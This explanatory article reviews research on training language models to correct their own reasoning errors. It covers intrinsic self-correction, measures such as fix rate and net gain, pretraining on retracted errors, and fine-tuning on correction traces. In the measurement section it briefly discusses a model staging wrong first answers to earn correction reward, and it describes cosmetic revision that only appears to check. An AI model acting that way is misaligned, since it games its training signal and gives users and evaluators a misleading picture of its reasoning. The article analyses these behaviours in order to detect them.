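# Training language models to recover from their own mistakes

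## What counts as recovering from a mistake

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. When it works through a mathematics problem or a piece of code, it writes out intermediate steps, some of which are wrong. It can't erase what it has written, so it recovers from a mistake by adding a sentence that withdraws the bad step and then a better step. Models often continue from the error instead.

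Several families of training methods aim to change this. Some show the model examples of errors followed by repairs, or written-out searches that include dead ends. Others reward it for reaching a right answer or for sound individual steps. With all of these methods, it is hard to show that the model has learned to repair its mistakes. Its score can rise just because its first answers got better, and it can fill its working with phrases of doubt without repairing anything. Telling these cases apart from actual recovery takes some knowledge of how models write and learn, and a small set of measures.

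### How a written error becomes context

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens written so far. A sampling procedure then draws one token and appends it to the text. The rule that gives these probabilities, π(next token | question, tokens so far), is the model's policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps a situation to the next action. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favors the most likely tokens.

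That rule applies equally to right and wrong tokens. Once a model has written "7 × 8 = 54", it conditions every later token on the 54, just as it does on the numbers in the question. Most text builds on the previous sentence rather than retracting it, so a continuation that uses the 54 will often be more likely than one that retracts it.

Language models' mistakes come only partly from a lack of knowledge. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Earlier errors also lead to more errors over long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that planting a higher rate of errors in a model's history lowered its accuracy at the hundredth turn,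 and that this affected larger models too.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models problems together with one or two wrong draft solutions and told them to verify each draft before solving. Most open-weight models' accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 10–20% compared with solving the problems without a draft. On one set, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 dropped only from 88.8% to 88.1%, though that set held just ten problems, each sampled 16 times. Labelling the draft as incorrect did not remove the effect. On the Game of 24, a puzzle whose solutions form small trees of arithmetic operations, new answers were closer in structure to the wrong draft than answers written without it.

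### Where a correction can happen

A model can correct itself within a single reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer. For example, it might write 54, then "wait, that is 56", and continue from 56 without another prompt.

A model can also recover in a second attempt. It finishes an answer, receives a fixed instruction to look for errors, and writes a new solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it doesn't reveal which. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this setting intrinsic self-correction, which means correcting an answer with no new information from outside the model. Repairs inside a single trace are also intrinsic, as long as nothing from outside enters the trace.

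A correction can also follow outside feedback, such as the output of a failed test, a calculator result, a search result or a remark from a person. This is an easier task, because the feedback partly or fully identifies the error. A model that repairs a program after reading an error message has shown that it can use a report of a mistake, but not that it would have found the mistake alone.

### How training changes a model

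Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller set of prompts and model responses that developers have chosen. A response that contains an error and its repair is a correction trace, which the model learns to imitate.

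Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. The model writes several responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from a checker program that compares the final answer with a known solution. For code, it can come from a set of tests. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a checker during training but not at test time.

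Most such training also includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from drifting too far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution departs from another, and here it compares the model in training with a fixed reference copy. Training then maximises the average of

reward − β × KL(current policy, reference policy),

where a large β ties the model closely to the reference and a small β lets it move.

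Reinforcement learning typically uses on-policy data, which is text that the current version of the model has just produced, whereas a fine-tuning set often comes from an earlier version or another model. The errors in such a set may differ from those the trained model goes on to make, a mismatch known as distribution shift. In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it gives the same score to a solution that was right throughout and to one that went wrong and recovered, and does not favour recovery as such.

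### The early failure of prompting

Huang and colleagues found that asking models to correct their own answers mostly made them less accurate. Researchers had hoped that asking would be enough before training for correction became common. In the tests, the model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 43.5%. The models could not reliably judge whether their answers were right. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant, the researchers suspected that asking for a review made the model more likely to choose a different option.

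Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in earlier papers to the way the experiments were designed. Some papers used the known solution to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, so revision could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K. Another paper asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but its first prompt didn't clearly state that all of them had to appear. It then credited self-correction with adding the missing ones. When the first prompt included that requirement, initial coverage of the concepts rose to 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

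*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature and found no major work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. It identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could refine an answer when reliably told what was wrong with it but could seldom work that out themselves. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Large-scale fine-tuning also helped, which is part of the case for training.

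With newer models, self-correction helps on some tasks but still often lowers accuracy on others. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on SAT, a logic problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on SAT but fell by half a point on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a reasoning benchmark. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three tasks. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

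### Measuring a correction

The basic measures compare a first answer with a revised one over the same set of problems.

- First-attempt accuracy is the share of problems answered correctly before any revision.
- The fixed share is the share of all problems that revision turns from wrong to right.
- The broken share is the share of all problems that revision turns from right to wrong.
- Net gain is accuracy after revision minus first-attempt accuracy, in percentage points.
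- The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right.

Only a change from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, can move the total. So:

final accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + fixed share − broken share.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, before training it to correct itself. The model got 52.6% of the problems right at first. When it revised its answers, it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, which lowered its score to 41.4%. The model therefore repaired some of its mistakes even though its score fell by 11.2 points.

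The fix rate can mislead as well, because its denominator varies from model to model. Zhang reports a fix rate of 35.0% both for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and for Llama-3.1-70B on the reading questions. The smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1. The larger model was also much more careful, breaking 5.4% of its right answers against 19.1%. But it had started at 89%, so it had many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. Zhang writes the relation as

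net gain = (1 − first-attempt accuracy) × fix rate − first-attempt accuracy × harm rate,

where the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision breaks. At 90% first-attempt accuracy, a harm rate of 5% costs 4.5 points, and the model must fix 45% of its errors just to break even.

The smaller model's gain is somewhat suspect too, because much of it may reflect a poor first attempt, caused for instance by the prompt or the length limit. The model solved only 17.4% of GSM8K at the first attempt, whereas Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size, solved 86.5% of the GSM8K questions that Jia and Mu (2026) gave it in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

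An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Three models each face 1,000 problems, and all three finish with 640 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 600 | 640 | 300 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 60 | 0 | 340 |
| Right answers broken | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Net gain (points) | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Fix rate | 15% | 0% | 48.6% |

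Model B changes none of its answers. If training for correction produced it, the outcome is behavior collapse, in which the model gives its best answer first and then changes little or nothing. A user may be happy with Model B because it reaches 64% with one attempt, but that result is not evidence of recovery.

Model C has by far the highest net gain, but the figures in its column don't show why. It may be a weak solver that revises very well, or it may be able to solve 600 of the problems on the first attempt but stage mistakes because training rewards correcting them. A training score equal to net gain would rank Model C first in either case. Distinguishing the two requires its first-attempt accuracy before training. If that was 30%, the repairs are genuine, but if it was 60%, training has taught the model to give wrong answers first.

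The same before-and-after comparison shows where an improvement comes from. Suppose that before training, Model A answered 55% of problems correctly on the first attempt, then fixed 3% and broke 3%, finishing at 55%. Training has then raised its final accuracy by nine points, of which five come from better first answers, three from fixing more wrong answers and one from breaking fewer right ones. If a paper reported only the nine-point gain, readers could not tell whether the model had learned to correct itself.

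These figures do not show some failures, such as cosmetic revision, which is text that sounds like checking or correcting but leaves the error in place. A model that writes a page of doubt and then confirms its wrong answer scores the same as one that writes nothing further. A single reasoning trace also has no official first answer, so researchers have to either look for candidate answers, which appear in the trace before the final one, or plant an error and see what final answer the trace reaches.

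### Comparison with fresh samples

A second attempt can succeed by luck. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a given problem and answers it twice, without looking back at its first answer. The chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − p) × p, and the chance of going from right to wrong is the same. Redrawing an answer in this way therefore fixes some wrong answers without any correction, but on average it breaks as many right ones. Model A fixed 60 wrong answers and broke 20 right ones. If those 60 fixes had come from redrawing, about 60 right answers would have been broken, so the benefit of revision here is that it broke about 40 fewer.

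d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide figures to hold against this yardstick. They ran small models once, then again with an added cue to reconsider. Over 320,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, far from the balance that luck would give. On cryptic crosswords the counts were 5,380 and 5,004, which is close to it.

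Revision also takes more computation than a single answer, so it has to beat other uses of the same amount of computation. The usual alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of voting with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for voting. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell over repeated rounds of refinement but rose steadily with more votes. Revision can work better in models trained to do it. Kumar and colleagues report that their trained models gained more from dividing a fixed amount of computation between samples and revisions than from using it all on samples.

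Kamoi and colleagues require any claim that self-correction beats other methods to include a comparison using similar amounts of compute. Many positive results lack this comparison. Stav and colleagues left a comparison with self-consistency to future work, so their SAT results show that a second pass helps, but not that self-correction is the best use of that pass.

### A model's own errors and inserted ones

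Natural errors are hard to study because they are scarce on easy problems, differ from model to model, and are often hard to locate. Researchers therefore often insert a wrong step into a correct solution and let the model continue. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) makes a related distinction between situational reflection, where the faulty reasoning comes from another source, and self-reflection, where the model produced it.

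Inserting errors helps experimenters find out why a model leaves its own mistake uncorrected, as Tsui (2025) explains in *Self-Correction Bench*. The model may lack the knowledge to fix the mistake, or it may have the knowledge and fail to apply it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by showing the model the same mistake in two settings. Tsui used this design to identify a self-correction blind spot, in which models correct an error in a user's message but miss the identical error in their own text.

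The drawback is that the inserted error is usually in a problem the model can solve. Jia and Mu, for example, kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly, then inserted steps such as a confident assertion of the wrong option. They concede that no model would write such steps unprompted. A model's own errors occur mostly on problems at the limit of its ability. When Tsui presented models with their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

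*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models on reasoning with inserted errors. Every model showed some ability to recover within a single response, but the errors lowered success rates by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was the exception. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial mistakes and found them much worse at correcting their own mistakes than artificial ones. Claims about recovery therefore need to be tested on errors the trained model itself produces.

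### Why counting "wait" proves nothing

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "actually" before going back over a step, and it is tempting to treat the words as a count of corrections. Accuracy can rise without them. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models which almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed nearly absent. One model climbed from 10.8% to 91.4% and produced "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.)

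Models can also use the words of self-reflection without any benefit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, and reports that nearly half of its responses containing self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for actual changes of strategy in the middle of a trace, not just the words. In their smallest model's mathematics traces, 14.4% of those with a change were correct, compared with 32.7% of the rest. Hard problems alone could produce that gap, since they make both changes of strategy and wrong answers more likely. When they compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank to about eight percentage points.

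A model can also recover without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu planted a wrong step and sorted the continuations into those that followed the error to a wrong answer, those that openly corrected it, and those that reached the right answer as if the step were not there. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B recovered silently 94.5% of the time and openly corrected the error 1.6% of the time. A keyword search misclassified many of these cases because it missed silent recoveries and counted correction words that belonged to the planted text.

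Using another language model as the judge is of limited help. Jia and Mu found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the share of non-failures classed as silent from 4.0% to 89.2%, and Kou and colleagues found that automated judges could reverse trends that human readers saw. Judgments of whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer were stable in Jia and Mu's study, where the two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases.

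The words can still serve as evidence if the experiment includes a control. Kou and colleagues treat the marker as an alarm. They give the model two copies of the same partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and record whether a word of doubt follows within two sentences. The hit rate is how often it follows the error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it follows the correct copy. Their sensitivity measure is

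d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that writes "wait" after 60% of errors and after 60% of correct steps has a d′ of zero, however thoughtful it sounds. In the released reinforcement learning run for OLMo-3, an open model that already used the word, training made the alarm better at telling errors from correct steps and also readier to go off.

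## Pretraining on wrong steps followed by retractions

Writers who notice a mistake usually delete it instead of publishing it with a retraction, so pretraining text contains few errors followed by corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, conjectured that this shortage is why models don't correct themselves while generating text. They tested the idea by building a pretraining set full of mistakes followed by retractions and comparing it with a set that had no errors.

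### The problems and the inserted errors

A program generates the problems, which imitate grade-school word problems but need more steps. Each one describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of film studios in a school and the number of backpacks in each studio, and the task is to find one of them. The solution works through the quantities in order, with one sentence for each that names the quantity and then gives its calculation. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round to 0 on reaching 23. This keeps the calculations easy, so the difficulty lies in choosing what to compute next.

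The most common mistake on these problems is to name a quantity before computing everything it depends on. The program has a record of all the dependencies, so it can insert this mistake anywhere. At the start of each sentence, with probability p, it inserts the opening of a sentence about a quantity that can't be computed yet, followed by a special token, BACK, which retracts the opening. After each error it may insert another with the same probability, so several errors can precede the correct sentence. Ye and colleagues call p the retry rate and the resulting text retry data.

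The chance of at least one error before a given step is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of errors per step is therefore

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.2 this gives 0.25, or one error for every four steps. At p = 0.5 it gives 1, so the text contains as many retracted openings as correct sentences.

The models were small, with the 12-layer design of GPT-2, and were trained only on these problems. Every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for the medium-difficulty problems. Errors take up some of those tokens, so a model trained on retry data saw fewer problems than one trained on clean solutions. The medium training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest medium test problems needed 23, so the hardest tests required longer solutions than any the models had seen. A solution counted as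 correct only if every intermediate step was right.

### Accuracy and the number of retractions

Accuracy rose with the retry rate, and most of all on the longest problems.

| Retry rate p | Expected errors per step | Accuracy on 23-operation problems | Average accuracy over all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 0 | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 83.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 90.6% | 94.9% |
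| 0.2 | 0.25 | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 93.6% | 97.5% |

In a second version of the medium problems, where the question comes before the description, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 94.5%. (Each accuracy figure is the best of four, from two training runs and two ways of generating the answer.)

Ye and colleagues also tried masking the errors, which leaves the wrong words in the text but excludes them from the training loss. The model still gets the errors as context but isn't trained to produce them. Masking made little difference to accuracy, which at p = 0.5 on the 23-operation problems was 94.8% with masking and 93.6% without.

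A model can train on many unmasked errors without making more of them because each wrong opening is usually less likely than each correct one. At p = 0.2, a correct opening follows 80% of the time, so a model that picks likely continuations will pick a correct one. At p = 0.5, the errors are divided among many possible wrong openings. If two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not, each correct opening has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. At low temperature, the model therefore chooses a correct opening nearly every time, although half of the openings it saw in training were wrong. Consistent with this, the trained models averaged fewer than 0.3 retractions per correct solution at p = 0.2, even on long problems, and between two and four at p = 0.5 without masking.

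The retraction matters too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-2B model on a mix of sound reasoning and uncorrected flawed reasoning. The model's math accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share grew from 25% to 100%.

It is harder to explain why the errors help at all. With masking, the model learns to write only correct steps and BACK tokens, which is close to what clean data teaches. The main difference is that retry data puts errors in the context, so the model has practised continuing after a wrong opening many millions of times, which a model trained on clean data has never done. The errors may also help the model choose a better step in the first place, because each BACK marks some quantity as not yet computable.

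The published figures don't separate these two effects, which correspond to fixing errors and improving first answers. At p = 0.2, correct solutions averaged fewer than 0.3 retractions, so at least 70% of them contained none. On the 23-operation problems, the model therefore solved between 64% and 92% without retracting anything, while the model trained on clean data solved 78%. Retractions could account for the whole gain or for hardly any of it. A count of correct solutions that contain a retraction would narrow this range.

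A similar experiment outside language provides enough detail to show that error data can raise accuracy mostly through better first answers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, trained models to predict the amino acids of a peptide, a short protein, from mass spectrometer data. In some training sequences, they replaced one amino acid with a wrong one, added a token meaning "reflect", and then gave the right one. With such errors in 90% of the training sequences, the share of peptides predicted entirely correctly rose from about 52% to 60%, averaged over nine species. But the trained model used the reflection token in only 4.5% of sequences, and only 12.7% of those reflections corrected an error. About two thirds repeated the original amino acid. Visible corrections therefore affected well under 1%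 of sequences, far too few to explain a gain of eight points. Zhang, Wei and colleagues attribute part of the gain to less overfitting, since the constantly changing errors stopped the model from memorising its training sequences. Overfitting can't explain the result of Ye and colleagues, who generated fresh problems throughout training.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

A model trained only on error-free solutions already carries some information about its own mistakes. To show this, Ye and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Right after the model names a quantity, the probe predicts whether that quantity can be computed yet, with 99% accuracy across all quantities.

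They then used the probe during generation. Whenever it signalled an error, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and sampled again from there, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones, did no better even when it kept 32. Pretraining on retry data had reached about 95%. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one and trying again at random.

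This contrast is weaker than the 99% suggests, because that figure covers every quantity the probe was tested on, and most of those are easy to judge. When the model had made a mistake, the probe recognised it only about 60% of the time. Resampling makes this weakness worse, because the retries end as soon as the probe accepts a sentence, even a wrong one. When Ye and colleagues replaced the probe with a perfect detector, the same random resampling improved accuracy significantly. So part of the model's apparent inability to correct mistakes is the probe's failure to detect them. Retry data still has a practical advantage, since one model detects and corrects mistakes in a single pass, without a separate detector.

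### Adding the skill after pretraining

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so it matters whether fine-tuning can teach the model to correct its mistakes. Ye and colleagues first tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small change to some of them. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), where r is the rank, and uses W + BA in place of W. With d = 768, as in these models, and r = 8, LoRA learns 12,288 numbers per matrix instead of 589,824.

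They took models pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with p = 0.2. For the medium problems, they used as much retry data as in a full pretraining run. With low-rank fine-tuning, accuracy on the 23-operation problems fell from 77.7% to 63.3% at the lowest rank and reached 78.8% at the highest, 256, or 79.1% with the errors masked. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same amount of retry data raised it to 88.3%. The fully fine-tuned model averaged 96.9% over all test sets, slightly above the 96.2% for pretraining on retry data from the start, but it had trained on twice as many tokens in total. Training on retry data alone for that doubled number of tokens gave about the same accuracy, so starting with clean data didn't reduce the amount of training needed.

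Ye and colleagues suggest that LoRA falls short because finding an alternative after a mistake requires a model to revise its internal computations, which a small change to the weights can't teach it to do. The peptide counterpart fits this view, since a model that saw the reflection token only in fine-tuning never used it at test time. But the LoRA updates changed only the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer. The other weights stayed frozen even at rank 256, so the obstacle may have been which weights could change rather than how many.

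Ye and colleagues strongly discourage teaching correction through fine-tuning and recommend putting errors into pretraining. That advice is broader than their experiment, which started from models pretrained on data with no retractions. Ordinary pretraining data contains at least some, and fine-tuning an ordinary model on correction traces reduced the self-correction blind spot that Tsui describes by 76%.

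Results from a recent pilot with short training runs were less encouraging. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on corrections written by a teacher model that could see the solution, keeping only those that a checker accepted. The trained models got steadily better at predicting corrections for new questions. But when they had to continue from an error, they did worse than models trained without the corrections. The test used only 25 questions for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one, and training lasted only 48 updates, so the result is weak evidence about longer training. It does show that a model can learn to assign higher probability to a correction without writing one when it is needed.

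### Cheap substitutes for real mistakes

Outside synthetic problems, no program can identify which steps are wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore looked for errors that a developer could insert without understanding the solution. The best method takes a correct solution, copies the name of the quantity in a later sentence to the current position, and adds BACK. Usually the model can't compute that quantity yet, so training on this text discourages it from skipping ahead, but sometimes it can, and the text retracts a correct step.

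These fake mistakes worked about as well as real ones when there were few of them. At p = 0.1 the average over all test sets was 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for real mistakes at the same rate and 91.8% for clean data. At p = 0.5 the average fell to 74.6%, whereas real mistakes gave their best result at that rate. The likely reason is that a high rate of fake mistakes teaches the model to retract good steps. Models trained on fake mistakes also retracted more often at test time.

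One variant drew the fake mistake from any quantity in the problem that the solution had not yet mentioned. It helped less, with a best average of 93.5% at p = 0.2.

### Limits of the synthetic task

The experiment includes only one kind of error, and the retraction always comes straight after the wrong name, before the model has computed anything from it. The training therefore has no examples of the harder kind of recovery, where a model detects a mistake several steps later and has to work out which of its conclusions to discard. The task also excludes arithmetic errors, misread questions and false beliefs about the world, all of which are problems for ordinary models. Most writing also has no fixed list of next steps from which to choose a wrong one to insert.

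The errors in the training data also resembled the errors that the models went on to make. Success on such a task is weak evidence of how models would perform under a distribution shift, and even a close resemblance may not be enough. Wu and colleagues built a generator of artificial multiplication errors that, given 10,000 tries, reproduced at least 95% of the exact errors that ordinary fine-tuned models made, but the gap described earlier between correcting artificial and natural errors remained. The models learned to correct errors during fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether starting in pretraining would have closed the gap.

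### Reflection and error data in ordinary pretraining

Ordinary pretraining seems to give models some ability to recover from errors, even when nobody adds error data. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a study by the company Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OLMo-2, an open family of models. The researchers gave each checkpoint a chain of reasoning from another source that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. Six question sets covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a question set, the checkpoint recovered at least once. Accuracy also rose with the amount of pretraining computation, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84 across the question sets.

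The results were weaker when the models had to correct their own errors. At least one recovery occurred in 154 of the 240 pairings, and the correlation between pretraining computation and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. Pretraining computation correlated more strongly, from 0.49 to 0.88, with how often the models openly acknowledged an error. More pretraining made models more likely to admit a mistake but did less to help them fix it. The researchers read this as a natural order of development, with reflection coming before correction. Cosmetic revision, in which a model admits an error without fixing it, would produce the same pattern. The questions were hard by design, since the set kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. A single recovery on such questions is a low standard, which an occasional lucky answer could meet.

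Pretrained models rarely reflect without a prompt such as "Wait." *From Emergence to Control* (2025) observed spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of cases on 500 competition problems. The model's internal states still differed between reflective and non-reflective text, which again suggests that the model represents information it does not express in its output.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text itself in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They first used a language model to search 200,000 mathematical web documents for four habits: backtracking, checking results, setting subgoals and working backwards from a goal. Backtracking and checking were infrequent, which supports the conjecture that pretraining text offers few corrections to learn from. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one from documents rich in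 the four habits and one from documents with almost none, and had a model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on one set or the other, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. The version pretrained on the habit-rich set came to match Qwen-2.5-3B, a stronger model on that puzzle, while the control improved little.

The matched control makes this good evidence that a modest amount of text can change what a model gains from later training. It is weaker evidence about error correction, because all four habits varied together and the experiment measured success at the puzzle, not the share of errors fixed.

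Developers now include such text on a larger scale during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses less text, chosen more carefully. About 8% of the 100 billion mid-training tokens for *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo-2, came from written-out reasoning. Just under 1% was "meta-reasoning" data, in which stronger models worked through tasks such as debugging a program or reconstructing a problem from its answer. In a small trial, adding this data and some puzzles with checkable answers to ordinary web text raised accuracy from 6.3% to 13.6% on a mathematics benchmark and from 7.9% to 19.5% on a programming one. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.2% to 53.7%. In another trial, the meta-reasoning data added about 14 points in mathematics over a baseline that already contained mathematics and code. The mid-training data may be one reason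 OLMo-3 was already writing "wait" when its reinforcement learning began.

The timing of such data also seems to matter. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared adding reasoning data during pretraining with adding it only in fine-tuning, and found that adding it early gave a lead that grew through later training, reaching 19% on expert-level benchmarks. That fits Ye and colleagues' advice to start early, but the data was general reasoning, not specifically errors and repairs. Ye and colleagues' experiment on synthetic problems still needs to be repeated with ordinary models, comparing training on equal amounts of text with and without retracted errors and recording both first-attempt accuracy and the fix rate.

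### Models that can overwrite a token

Diffusion language models avoid part of the problem because they can replace a wrong token instead of adding a retraction after it. Such a model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in several at each step until none are left. Tokens chosen in the same step can clash, and a token that looked plausible when most of the text was hidden can turn out wrong once more is visible. In the basic procedure, these errors stay in place and lead to worse choices in later steps. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) adds a small network that estimates the chance that each visible token is correct. Every few steps, the system masks the most doubtful tokens again, and the model refills them using the additional context. The network learns from the model's own mistakes by training on guesses the model made when much of the text was hidden, placed in a version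 where more is visible. RemeDi, an earlier method, used random wrong tokens, which are less like the errors a model makes. BackPlay gave a better balance of speed and quality on mathematics and code. Once the system has masked a wrong token, later choices no longer depend on it, whereas a model that writes from left to right keeps its retracted step in context. The model can still refill the position with the same wrong token, so BackPlay waits before masking that position again.

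## Fine-tuning on examples of corrected mistakes

Fine-tuning a model to correct itself requires examples of corrected mistakes, which usually come from language models. What the model learns from these examples depends on where the mistake and the correction came from.

### Pairing answers and keeping successful revisions

The easiest method joins two answers that the model wrote separately. A developer samples many solutions to each problem, checks them against the known answer, and places a right solution after a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues call fine-tuning on such pairs Pair-SFT. Any problem with at least one right and one wrong solution yields a training example. But the model wrote the right solution without seeing the wrong one, so the pair doesn't show how to get from the error to the correction.

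In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model answers each problem and then revises its answer. A checker keeps only the cases in which a wrong answer became right, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the process. These cases are scarce, because a model not yet trained to correct itself seldom fixes a wrong answer, and they contain only the kinds of repair that the model could already make.

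### Leaving the mistake out of the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning on a correction trace would train the model to write the mistake as well as the repair. Many methods therefore mask the mistake, using the loss

L = − Σ mₜ × log P(token t | question, earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for tokens in the mistake and 1 for the rest. *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) gives the reason for doing this: the aim is a model that corrects itself when it happens to go wrong, not one that deliberately writes a wrong answer first.

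In Ye and colleagues' synthetic problems, masking the mistakes made little difference, because a correct opening remained the most likely one at every step. This no longer holds when every trace begins with a complete wrong solution, because the training data then contains no correct first answers.

Some methods mask more than the wrong answer. *Agentic-R1* (2025) also leaves out code that failed to run. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks the wrong first answer and trains the model on a critique and a revision. If the critique confirms the first answer, the trace ends there, which teaches the model when to stop.

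Masked fine-tuning only makes the correction more likely. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead pairs two continuations of the same wrong step and trains the model to prefer the one that corrects the error over the one it would write if it built on the error.

### Results on MATH

Kumar and colleagues built Pair-SFT and STaR training sets from Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to MATH problems. They also made a version of each set that added right-to-right traces, in which both answers are correct, to discourage the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. The table shows results on 500 test problems, with fix rates calculated from the other columns.

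| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain (points) | Fixed share | Broken share | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right traces | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| STaR with right-to-right traces | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

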